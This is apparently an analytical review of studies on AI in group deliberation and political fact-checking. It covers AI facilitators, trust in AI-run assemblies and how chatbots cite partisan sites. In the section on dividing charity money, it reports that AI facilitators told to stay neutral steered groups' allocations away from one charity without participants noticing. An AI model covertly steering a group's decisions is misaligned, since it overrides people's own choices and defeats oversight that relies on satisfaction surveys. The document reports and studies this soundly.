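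### Dividing real money

Statements in the Habermas Machine experiments had no consequences outside the research. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three decided how to divide $7,200 among nine charities. The two experiments involved 846 people, some of whom took part twice, for a total of 879 participants.

Each group completed three rounds, each with three charities. Members privately proposed how to split the money, discussed it for five minutes in a live text chat, and then privately proposed a split again. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the final payout, so members had a reason to compromise.

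The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three AI models as facilitators. The second, with 675, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with two different sets of instructions and compared both versions with having no facilitator. One version summarised the discussion. The other looked for common problems, such as one person dominating or a group agreeing without giving reasons, and stepped in when it found one. Both had instructions to stay neutral and not to introduce their own ideas. On the consensus scale, 100 means perfect agreement and 25 is the level expected by chance.

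| Second experiment, averages | No facilitator | Summariser | Problem-spotter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Words written by the three people | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words written by the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality in number of messages (variance) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

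Neither facilitator raised consensus significantly, but there was little room for improvement because more than half of the groups without a facilitator ended in perfect agreement. The facilitators also didn't make participation more equal. The summariser was supposed to help people talk, but it wrote more words than the three people combined.

The facilitators did change where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotter than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. The average charity received a third of the money in its round, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of a typical share. Parisi and colleagues assigned the order of the conditions at random, so this is reasonable evidence of steering.

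The transcripts suggest how it happened. Facilitators often repeated the exact splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones, and a repeated number can become the starting point for everyone else. But this can't fully explain the result, because repeating unusual proposals could just as easily have raised the fund's share. Both facilitators used the same Gemini model, so the model's own tendencies might have contributed.

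The researchers did not plan the steering analysis in advance. With two facilitators and nine charities, there were 18 comparisons, so some differences would appear by chance. The effect on the women's fund (p < 0.001) remains significant after correcting for that many comparisons. I am more cautious about the test itself, which assumes independent observations.

Three people who have just discussed and agreed on a split are not independent, so the true uncertainty may be larger than the test implies.

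Most participants still preferred having a facilitator, especially those who cared how the money was divided. Across the two facilitators, their most common reason was that it included everyone (196 comments). Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", since neither the message counts nor the ratings for feeling heard improved. That may be slightly harsh, because a recap that mentions a quiet member's idea could make the discussion more inclusive without that person typing any more. But we would then expect the ratings for feeling heard to have improved.

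Parisi and colleagues also write that participants trusted the process more under the conditions where steering occurred, but the evidence for this is weak. Their published questionnaire has no question about trust, and people rated their group's teamwork slightly lower with a facilitator (4.4) than without one (4.5). The experiment does support the claim that people preferred a facilitator that was shifting their money, and apparently didn't hold the shift against it. They could hardly have noticed the shift, because a group sees only its own discussion and the effect appears only in averages over many groups. An organiser who relied on satisfaction surveys would miss it too.

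The experiment had no human facilitators, who might steer a group just as much. A human chair can influence a committee by repeating one proposal and forgetting another. But a single AI model could chair thousands of meetings and push them all in the same direction.

### Contested questions without rival parties

Neither research team brought together committed supporters of rival parties. The Habermas Machine experiments covered topics such as immigration and Brexit, and group members began on different sides in about 77% of the rounds in the main experiments. But the researchers did not form the groups by party, and nobody had to defend the result to fellow party members. Brexit was perhaps the closest to a test of entrenched political identity, and views on it did not change. The charity experiment had no partisan conflict, and Parisi and colleagues describe it as a low-conflict task.

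A 2025 project also used AI to look for common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Their conflict is far more serious than any in these experiments, but peacebuilders have already decided to work with the other side.

An average over all participants can hide a partisan split. If a group of voters were half left-wing and half right-wing, a 56% preference for the AI's statements could mean 56% on each side, or 70% on one and 42% on the other. The main article on the Habermas Machine gives no breakdown by party. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) describes an "AI penalty" in Germany, which suggests that the people who most distrust AI may also decline to take part.

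Real stakes would also give people a reason to manipulate the system. Tessler and colleagues note that the system depends on people reporting their views sincerely. A party could tell its supporters to exaggerate their complaints in the critique round, because critiques tend to move the statement towards the minority. The researchers leave open whether people would take part in good faith when the result mattered, and whether the system could survive a political fight over it.

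*Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik, comments on the Habermas Machine study and two others in the same issue of *Science*. According to Ball in *Critical mass*, they argue that protecting democracy requires as much attention to institutions, electoral rules and the behaviour of elites as to individuals' attitudes. Ball adds that in one of the other two studies, measures that reduced hostility between partisans did not necessarily reduce support for political violence or undemocratic practices.

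Their argument doesn't count against using an AI mediator in a town meeting, where the residents themselves may be the main obstacle to agreement. It matters more in national politics, where supporters of two parties could write a fair joint statement on asylum and both party leaders might still decide they had more to gain from continuing the quarrel.

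## Must trust come before AI-assisted deliberation?

Everyone in the Habermas Machine experiments had already agreed to take part, so the experiments can't show who would have refused. A real assembly depends on volunteers. If people on one political side decline because they distrust AI, an AI mediator that works well in a laboratory may have too few people from that side to mediate between the two. But trust could also develop during deliberation, which would give organisers less reason to wait for it before starting.

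### Who would stay away?

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 German adults in February 2025, with quotas to match the population on age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, drawn from a list of 12 that included choosing topics, summarising contributions and checking facts. "AI tools" did the work in three of the six, chosen at random, and human moderators did it in the other three. The wording was otherwise nearly identical. After each description, people rated how interested they would be in such a session and how good they expected it to be.

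Average interest was 0.30 points lower on a seven-point scale when AI did the task. The share of ratings above the midpoint fell from 47.4% to 40.0% for interest, and from 56.9% to 47.5% for expected quality. Because the assignment was random, the mention of AI must have caused the drop. The drop was small compared with the differences between people (about 0.15 standard deviations). The design may also have exaggerated it, because everyone read about both AI and human moderators and could compare them, whereas a real invitation would describe only one.

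People were especially reluctant to have AI summarise contributions, map arguments or combine opinions, the tasks researchers consider most promising for it. They rated AI fact-checking about as highly as human fact-checking. American polls had suggested the reverse. People may be warier of AI summaries because a summary attributes words to the participants themselves, while a fact-check is usually about someone else's claim.

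The penalty varied with what people thought of AI. The study estimated it at about 0.47 points for someone whose worry about AI's risks was one standard deviation above average, and about 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation below. It was also smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI for society, or who thought an AI could have a personality or a sense of morals. General attitudes to technology made no difference. Of the 761 people who said at least once that they had no interest in an AI-run session, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

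These results don't support the claim that people must trust AI before they will take part. Interest fell by about a sixth, which fits the weaker claim that distrust makes participation less likely. The main analysis includes how strongly people identify with a party but not which party, so it is still unclear whether the penalty differs between rival parties.

### How a good tool can attract the wrong sample

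Suppose a city invites 10,000 residents to an assembly, half from Camp A and half from Camp B. Camp B has more people who are wary of AI. Everyone has a 5% chance of volunteering if humans run the assembly, but if AI runs it, the chance for wary people falls to 1%. This example uses a much sharper drop than the German survey found so that the effect is easy to see.

| | Camp A | Camp B |
| --- | --- | --- |
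| Residents invited | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Of these, wary of AI | 1,000 (20%) | 2,500 (50%) |
| Volunteers if humans run it | 250 | 250 |
| Volunteers if AI runs it | 210 | 150 |
| Of these, wary of AI | 10 (5%) | 25 (17%) |

Camp A now supplies 58% of the volunteers. Organisers can correct this by giving each camp 50 seats, but a random draw from camp B's volunteers would fill only about eight of its seats with wary people, instead of 25. If wary people also worry more about issues such as privacy or automation at work, the assembly will hear too little about those issues. Even if the AI summarised every contribution perfectly, the result would still misrepresent camp B. Feedback forms wouldn't reveal the problem, because people who stayed away because of the AI wouldn't fill them in.

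Organisers could ask about attitudes to AI on the sign-up form and reserve seats for people who are wary of it. In this example, there would be just enough wary volunteers to fill them. But wary people who volunteer may be less worried than those who don't, so reserved seats are only a partial remedy.

Distrust of AI would add to a problem assemblies already have. In *Breaking the Bubble*, a field experiment in Brazil that did not involve AI, Blattner and Rasocha (2025) offered people substantial payments to talk to supporters of the other side and found that the most hostile partisans tend to avoid such conversations. An assembly could therefore lose its angriest members because they don't want to talk to their opponents, and using AI could also drive away some of its more cautious members.

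### Stated reluctance and actual behaviour

Surveys of interest are a poor guide to turnout. In spring 2026 the University of Turku in Finland invited all of its 16,071 degree students to Student Compass, an online discussion about how the university should regulate AI in its courses. Only 680 volunteered, or about 4%, although the organisers offered €80. Nearly half of the Germans' ratings had shown some interest in a human-run session. The two groups and the two offers are very different, but the contrast shows how little effort it takes to express interest. The German penalty could disappear when people receive a real invitation, or it could grow, since busy people may be looking for a reason to decline.

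Student Compass was also a randomised experiment. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes* (Jäske, Kulha and colleagues) describes a design that varied whether groups used AI to learn about the topic and whether they used it to combine their members' views. *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026) reports that 470 students took part in 86 small groups. Each group had about two hours and a trained human facilitator, and wrote three recommendations.

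The students were very satisfied. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the fairness of the drafting process 8.4 on average and the facilitator's impartiality 9.4. These averages combine the groups with and without AI. The final report leaves the comparison between them for a later publication, and the abstract of the conference paper gives no results. Still, the averages rule out very low average ratings from the students in the groups with AI. If the four versions of the process had equal numbers of students, and everyone in the version without any AI had given the maximum score for fairness, the rest would still have averaged about 7.9.

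Generalising from these students to the supporters of rival parties would be unwise. The topic probably attracted people interested in AI, and students of science and technology were overrepresented among the volunteers. The most common reason for taking part was money, which 89% mentioned. Using AI did not make the students uncritical of it. Their recommendations included open disclosure of AI use and, in most courses, the freedom not to use generative AI at all.

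A German town has also tried a chatbot in a citizens' assembly. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a system that answered questions using material from the assembly's experts. Participants could use it whenever they liked, so researchers could compare wary participants' earlier statements about AI with how often they used the chatbot. The abstract reports no findings.

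Tessler and colleagues found that people in their experiments often preferred the AI's statements to a human's, while the German survey found a penalty for AI. Perhaps people warm to AI once they have used it, or perhaps those who dislike it rarely join experiments. The German data only weakly support the idea that experience helps. People whose use of AI was one standard deviation above average had a penalty only about 0.05 points smaller, and their experience made no significant difference to the quality they expected. But using a chatbot at work differs from having one summarise your views fairly, so a good experience of deliberation might have a larger effect. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest sending real invitations to find out.

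### Accepting a lost vote

People who turn up may still reject the result. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied losers' consent, the willingness to accept a decision after losing the vote. They recruited 181 Americans online, aiming for a balance of liberals, moderates and conservatives, to vote on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and a strong priority for domestic workers. Whichever way people voted, the system announced the opposite result, so everyone lost.

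The experiment randomly assigned participants to neither, one or both of two activities. The first was a 45-minute spoken interview in which an AI asked about their lives, work and political views. The second was an interactive chart of other interviewees. A language model had used each interview to predict how strongly the person would support the proposal, and its predictions were 82% accurate. The chart showed this prediction and a score for how much relevant personal experience the person had described. Viewers had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high support, and could listen to recordings of the interviews.

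The chart had these effects on people who had not done the interview:

| Outcome | Effect of the chart (standard deviations) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding of how the group decided | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Change in policy views | 0.10 | 0.32 |

People trusted the process more without being persuaded to support the other side's policy, which is what losers' consent requires. But among people who had done the interview, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18, which is 0.53 less than among those who had not. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed people had invested more in the process and so took defeat harder. The interview made people feel more heard (0.51) but had no significant effect on most other outcomes. A city that copied the complete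 system might get much less extra trust from the chart than the headline result would suggest.

The chart was also compared with weak alternatives. People who didn't see it learned only that the vote had gone against them, and Fulay and colleagues accept that the version with neither part may have been artificially poor at bringing people together. One person who got that version said a percentage would have made the result more believable. A participant who had done the interview but not seen the chart called the process "rigged". No group saw a plain vote count without the personal stories, so the count alone might have had much of the same effect. Every group also read that a model had generated the proposals, so the study can't show whether people who lost the vote would have trusted a human-run process more.

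The trust the chart produced was partly misplaced. The researchers had fixed the result in advance and selected profiles so that the chart's average support would match it. One participant correctly suspected that the percentages weren't real, but felt reassured after hearing their own recording among the profiles. The recordings were genuine, but an official who wanted a particular result could choose real residents' stories in the same way, so a public version would need an independent check on which profiles people see.

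### Conversations that soften partisans

Some AI conversations can make people less extreme without first persuading them to trust the other side. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reports two experiments with 5,000 people on the platform deliberation.io. Washington, D.C. also tried the platform in city proceedings in July 2025, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025).

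The first experiment was about whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. Some participants had a Socratic dialogue with an AI that asked questions to make them examine their own reasoning. In *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, Braley (2025) specifies that this AI should give no answers or opinions of its own. Others wrote a paragraph alone, discussed their feelings with an AI, or had an AI correct their grammar. The Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions more than these alternatives.

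The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID. *Beyond argumentation* reports that, in the Socratic dialogue group, people with extreme views moderated them, endorsed fewer extreme comments and donated more across party lines. The donations are especially valuable as evidence of behaviour. Both groups used an AI, so the difference must come from what the AI did. Both groups felt equally in control.

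These effects may not last through a political campaign. Results after a month were mixed, and there was hardly any effect on issues that people hadn't discussed. The effects were largest on abortion, where the parties already agreed most, and among people who had little confidence in their opinion or tended to follow political leaders. A party leader who attacked the process could probably win many of these people back. A person with an extreme view of a policy may also be right about the facts, so more moderate views aren't necessarily more accurate.

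AI conversations can also reduce hostility towards the other camp, but the format matters. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 Americans to argue about issues such as postal voting in two sessions a fortnight apart. Most argued with a chatbot, and 58 wrote essays without AI. Some defended their own view, and others had to argue against it.

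People who defended their own view while the chatbot argued the other side became less hostile than people who argued against their own view (a difference of 0.21 standard deviations). A collaborative chatbot worked better than a combative one, but only for people arguing against their own view. Overall, the chatbot was no better than the essays at reducing hostility. Among people who defended their own view, chatbot users ended up 0.35 standard deviations less supportive of democratic norms than essay writers. The comparisons with essay writers are imprecise because there were so few of them, but they give organisers little reason to assume that people who become less hostile will also become more supportive of democratic norms.

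### Trust in the AI, the organiser or other participants

Attitudes to AI clearly have some effect on whether people take part, since the German survey changed almost nothing except whether a human or an AI did the task. Trust in other participants and in the count probably matters more for whether people accept a defeat. In the losers' consent experiment, hearing other people's reasons and seeing where they stood raised trust substantially, while a long conversation with the AI mostly made people feel heard.

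None of these experiments varied the organiser, although the organiser may matter most to rival parties. If an American federal agency ran a consultation, for example, the party out of power would probably be suspicious from the start, whoever or whatever wrote the summaries. Participants also need to believe that someone will act on the result, and a better language model can't commit anyone to doing so. The Turku students mostly believed that someone would act, with an average score of 7.8 out of 10. In Rannankallio's *Clear guidelines and training on the use of AI* (2026), the researcher Maija Jäske advises the university to agree in advance who will receive the outcomes of future discussions.

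Using AI can also damage trust in the organiser. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom to imagine a political campaign contacting them. People in both countries trusted the organisation less and found the contact less acceptable when a chatbot would contact them instead of a human. The negative effect appeared on five of the six outcomes, all except willingness to take part. A council could therefore fill its assembly and still damage its reputation by using AI. The damage might be smaller than for a campaign, because people expect a campaign to want something from them.

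Researchers would need a real consultation on a real decision to separate the three kinds of trust. They could first ask residents how far they trust AI, the council and supporters of the other party. They would then randomly vary whether an AI or a human writes the summaries, and whether the council's ruling party or a cross-party committee sends the invitation. After the vote, they would give some participants only the result, others the result and the vote count, and the rest the result, the count and other people's reasons. They would record who attends from each party, question people from both parties who lost the vote, and see who accepts a second invitation.

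AI-run and human-run assemblies would attract different people, so a difference in satisfaction might only reflect who came. A further set of invitations could solve this by announcing that a lottery will decide whether AI or humans write the summaries. Everyone who accepted would be willing to have either, and the lottery would make the two groups comparable. The ordinary invitations would still show how many people the AI puts off.

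Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 5% of people normally accept an invitation, and AI lowers this to 4% in one party but has no effect in the other. The researchers would need to send about 57,000 invitations for an 80% chance of detecting that difference between the parties at the usual 5% significance level. A large city could send that many, but it would have to let researchers randomise a consultation whose result its politicians might not like.

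## Do both camps accept AI fact-checks and evidence summaries?

In the German survey, people rated AI fact-checking about as highly as human fact-checking, but survey answers may not match what people do. On the social network X, anyone can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?", and Grok usually answers in public within about a minute. Researchers can therefore see which chatbots each party's supporters consult on X, and experiments have tested whether supporters believe the answers.

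### Who asks which chatbot

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The February 2026 draft counts 1,671,841 requests. The latest version, from September, has two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, give its count as 1,555,275.

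People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. X's overall political lean can't explain this, because the same users had access to both chatbots. The chatbots also often disagreed. According to the February draft, their ratings matched on 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false.

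These requests are weak evidence of trust. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X and found that 76.8% of users called on it only once. About 18% of the prompts were requests to verify something, and Grok's replies typically reached small audiences. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 later requests, from January and February 2026, and an AI classified about a quarter of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. A Republican who tags Grok under a Democrat's post may want support in the argument more than an answer.

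A chatbot has one advantage over professional fact-checkers, who can be criticised for which claims they choose to check, because a chatbot like Grok answers whatever users send it. Of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. In a database of verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations, only 8% were "true". A political camp that consults Grok will therefore sometimes hear that it was right, which rarely happens with professional fact-checkers. But only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, which a sceptical reader cannot check.

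### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

To test the chatbots' accuracy, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers. In the latest version, which covers 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. With so few posts, chance could easily produce a gap of 1.4 points. In the February draft, which covered 100 posts, the Grok bot on X was clearly behind the professionals. The newer result suggests that Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker did, but it doesn't show how today's Grok performs.

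Agreement of 59% may seem low for professionals. Suppose the only possible verdicts were true and false, and each fact-checker was right with probability p and made mistakes independently of the others. Two of them would then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

so agreement of 59.3% would mean that each was right about 72% of the time. A chatbot that agreed with them 57.9% of the time would be right about 68% of the time. A scale with more verdicts would change these numbers. More importantly, people who share the same mistakes agree more often without being right more often, so nobody can convert agreement into accuracy without knowing how far the mistakes overlap.

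A suspicious camp would worry about shared mistakes. In the February draft, both chatbots were also more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, as were professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary people in earlier research. The table gives two hypothetical explanations for such a result, using 100 posts from each party's accounts and assuming, for simplicity, that the chatbot and the professionals always agree.

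| | Nobody is biased | Chatbot and professionals share a lean to the left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republican posts that are really false | 50 | 40 |
| Democratic posts that are really false | 35 | 40 |
| Republican posts rated false | 50 | 50 |
| Democratic posts rated false | 35 | 35 |
| Agreement between chatbot and professionals | 100% | 100% |

If the raters share a political lean, they wrongly flag ten true Republican posts and miss five false Democratic ones. The ratings and the agreement among raters are the same in both columns, so hiring more fact-checkers of the same kind would not reveal which column is correct.

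A purely political explanation is less likely because Grok still rated Republican posts false more often, even though its developer has tried to make it less left-wing and Republicans prefer it. Both chatbots may still have learned from training text with a similar lean. The ratings also can't show how often each party's posts are false in general, because they cover only posts that users chose to question, and people from both parties questioned Republicans' posts more often.

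A camp that rejects professional fact-checkers can also produce its own benchmark. In August 2026, Issues & Insights (2026) published an audit in which the group Just Facts accused chatbots of left-wing bias. If Democrats cite chatbots' agreement with fact-checkers and Republicans cite an audit like this one, each side has evidence that its own supporters accept. Claims that both camps can later verify would be a better test, but many disputed claims never get an outcome as clear as a certified vote count or a written court ruling. Fact-checkers nominated by each party could at least rate the same posts, and researchers could report the chatbot's agreement with each group separately.

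### What happens when people see the name

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew which chatbot had written the check, their reactions split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity.

A chatbot's name doesn't affect the accuracy of its fact-check, so the split must come from its reputation. A difference in accuracy also doesn't seem to explain why only Grok divided people, since Grok's and Perplexity's rates of agreement with fact-checkers were about three points apart in the February draft. The most likely reason is that Americans associate Grok with Elon Musk, while many probably have no opinion about Perplexity's owners. If so, a public quarrel between those owners and one of the parties could quickly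 end Perplexity's apparent neutrality, even if its answers stayed the same.

This is the clearest evidence so far that an AI can be useful to both camps and still have a partisan reputation. A public body would be unwise to hide the name of the AI it uses, though this finding shows why organisers might be tempted to. If a council concealed which company's AI had written its fact-checks, the opposition would have a much better reason to distrust them.

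Telling people only that an AI wrote a fact-check, without naming the system, has less consistent effects. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three online experiments with 3,978 participants, in which fact-checks still helped people tell true from false when they knew AI was involved. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) reports two experiments in which AI fact-checkers mostly persuaded progressives, but the sample of 370 social media users in the United States and Britain was small for comparing political groups. An article on the LSE USAPP blog (2025), by contrast, suggests that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with misinformation. These results don't support a general claim that conservatives reject AI fact-checks.

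### Fact-checkers with a visible lean

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested whether some people accept a fact-check only from a chatbot on their own side. They built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, both running on GPT-5.1 with web search. The left-leaning one could use only outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the right-leaning one only outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. They also instructed each chatbot to convey the principles of its side. Participants weren't told outright that the chatbots had political leanings, but they saw examples of the outlets, and coloured badges marked each source as left or right.

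In the first of two experiments, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, balanced between true and false and between left and right. They then discussed four headlines with one chatbot and four with the other, and rated each headline again after at least one exchange. In the second experiment, 293 people chose which chatbot to use.

Both chatbots raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones, even when users thought the chatbot was politically distant from them. This distance did not change how well the chatbots corrected false headlines. It weakened their effect only for true headlines that were also politically distant from the user. For example, a conservative who saw a true headline that suited progressives would gain less trust in it if a progressive chatbot confirmed it than if a conservative or moderate one did.

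That exception fits the theory of biased advisers, since a conservative chatbot that confirms progressive news is going against its bias. The theory also predicts that people will discount a progressive chatbot that calls a conservative headline false, but He and colleagues found no such pattern. Perhaps a detailed explanation of why something is false persuades people regardless of its source.

These results seem to conflict with the party split over Grok. Unlike Grok, these chatbots were new to everyone, and no famous politician or businessman owned them. People also had to question them at least once and could do so at length, whereas someone who dislikes Grok can scroll past its answer. A visible lean in the sources may therefore be less damaging than a link to a person whom one camp dislikes. Each participant's first rating served as the comparison, so some of the change could come from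 thinking about a headline twice. But to explain all of it, rethinking would have to push ratings of true and false headlines in opposite directions.

The chatbots also changed people's trust in headlines when the fact-check was wrong or inconclusive, so an AI that persuades both camps may not be helping either. In earlier research cited by He and colleagues, fact-checkers influenced even people who distrusted them. This is evidence against the claim that people only believe sources they trust. Distrust may still weaken the effect, and it may stop people from asking for a fact-check.

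### Rewriting the news to sound less partisan

AI can also rewrite a partisan source to try to make it acceptable to the other side. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested this on opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American broadcaster. They picked the ten headlines out of twenty that a group of conservatives had found least trustworthy. An AI then replaced emotive words with milder synonyms without changing the content. In the first experiment, 179 Republicans saw each headline in either its original or its milder form, chosen at random. The milder wording did not affect how trustworthy or complete they found the headlines, or how willing they were to consider the view presented.

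In the second experiment, the AI changed both the wording and the framing of the headlines. Conservatives then gave higher ratings on all three questions, and liberals did not react against the new versions. The higher ratings are evidence that partisans' perception of bias in the news, known as the hostile media effect, depends partly on the text and not only on readers' loyalties.

The result is encouraging for using AI to summarise evidence from a source one camp dislikes. But participants saw only headlines and subheadings, so a higher rating for telling "the whole story" could hardly reflect what the article contained. The same technique would presumably make a misleading article look more trustworthy too. Feroz and Kunst also cite an earlier test in which chatbots that tried to remove bias often introduced errors or changed the meaning. If a city used AI to rewrite a partisan report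 for an assembly, it would need to check the new version against the original and let participants read both.

Asking another AI to predict readers' reactions is a poor substitute for asking the readers themselves. Feroz and Kunst had six OpenAI models simulate participants with the same backgrounds as the real ones. In the first experiment, all six models predicted a clear benefit from milder wording, but the human participants showed none. In the second, three models predicted a backlash among liberals that did not occur. The newest model tested was GPT-5. Later models may predict better, but the same comparison would be needed to find out.

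### How accurate are chatbots on politics now?

CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious errors of earlier models, although state and local sources still give voters a fuller picture. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* found that chatbots failed less often than search engines, the usual alternative, but it judged the two by different standards. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story or left a false premise unchallenged, while a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

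Other tests have had worse results. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. In the results published in May, nearly 36% of all answers about elections contained at least one factual error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's. When answers were biased, those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left and Grok's mostly leaned right. The previous summer, American readers had rated Grok as the most left-leaning major model, so findings of bias seem to depend heavily on both the model version and who is judging.

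Forum AI found that 90% of the election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", meaning they had a problem with at least one of the three. About 36% contained a factual error, so more than half of the answers apparently failed without one. The 90% figure therefore mixes qualities that need to be measured separately and should not be read as an error rate. All four companies have also released new models since May.

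Newer models still disagree about which claims are true. According to a Particle News summary, Lenz Research, which sells fact-checking, tested five systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The systems sorted 1,000 claims from users into four categories, from true to false, and all five agreed on 328. One system choosing "mostly true" instead of "true" was enough to break unanimity, but on 343 claims at least two systems were two or more categories apart. On those claims, supporters of rival parties could each cite a well-known AI that agreed with them.

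### Partisan sites posing as local news

A chatbot can get its facts right and still rely on one party's account of an election. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested seven chatbots before the November 2026 midterms. The election prompts involved twelve partisan websites made to look like local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites.

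That works out at 24 answers per chatbot, with these results:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

Apart from ChatGPT's lead, chatbots in adjacent rows of the table differ by no more than two answers, so the exact order means little. Still, Grok cited these sites least often, although it had made the most factual errors in Forum AI's study.

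Only one of the 168 answers identified a site it cited as partisan. The sites' names didn't make this clear either. The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, which is aligned with the Republicans. Both sites published material about Alaska's close Senate race. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes an article in which the analysts describe voters receiving partisan talking points "in the guise of neutral news summaries".

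Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. These shares add up to exactly 48.2%, so no answer cited sites from both sides. The progressive networks published much more during the period, so the imbalance doesn't prove that the chatbots are biased toward progressive sources. But Republicans have good reason to object either way, and a party could get its sites cited more often just by publishing more.

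The analysts chose prompts that involved such sites, so the audit doesn't show that half of all AI answers about elections cite them. They also didn't measure whether the answers were false or changed anyone's vote. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Even so, the missing disclosures are easy to verify and should be fairly easy to fix. For example, a chatbot that cites The Alaska Navigator could include the name of whoever runs it in the same sentence.

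### Choosing the evidence in advance

Organisers can avoid much of this by giving the AI a fixed set of documents. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. Each model had to choose among PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". For any one label, the score is

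F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

where p is the share of the model's uses of the label that were correct and r is the share of the claims with that label that it found. The final score is the average over the six labels, and 1 is perfect.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models relying on their own knowledge scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Extra reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's often found nothing useful. When the researchers gave the models relevant summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best setup's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. Companies have since replaced many of these models, so the low scores are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the large gain from better evidence will probably hold up better.

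This result is weaker evidence for AI fact-checking than it appears, because the summaries came from the organisation whose verdicts the models had to predict. The test mainly shows that a model can find an existing fact-check and apply it. Models do worse when no such check exists yet. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about claims just before it publishes its own articles on them. The models made multiple errors, including accepting a fake council poster as official, and Full Fact warns particularly against relying on them for breaking news.

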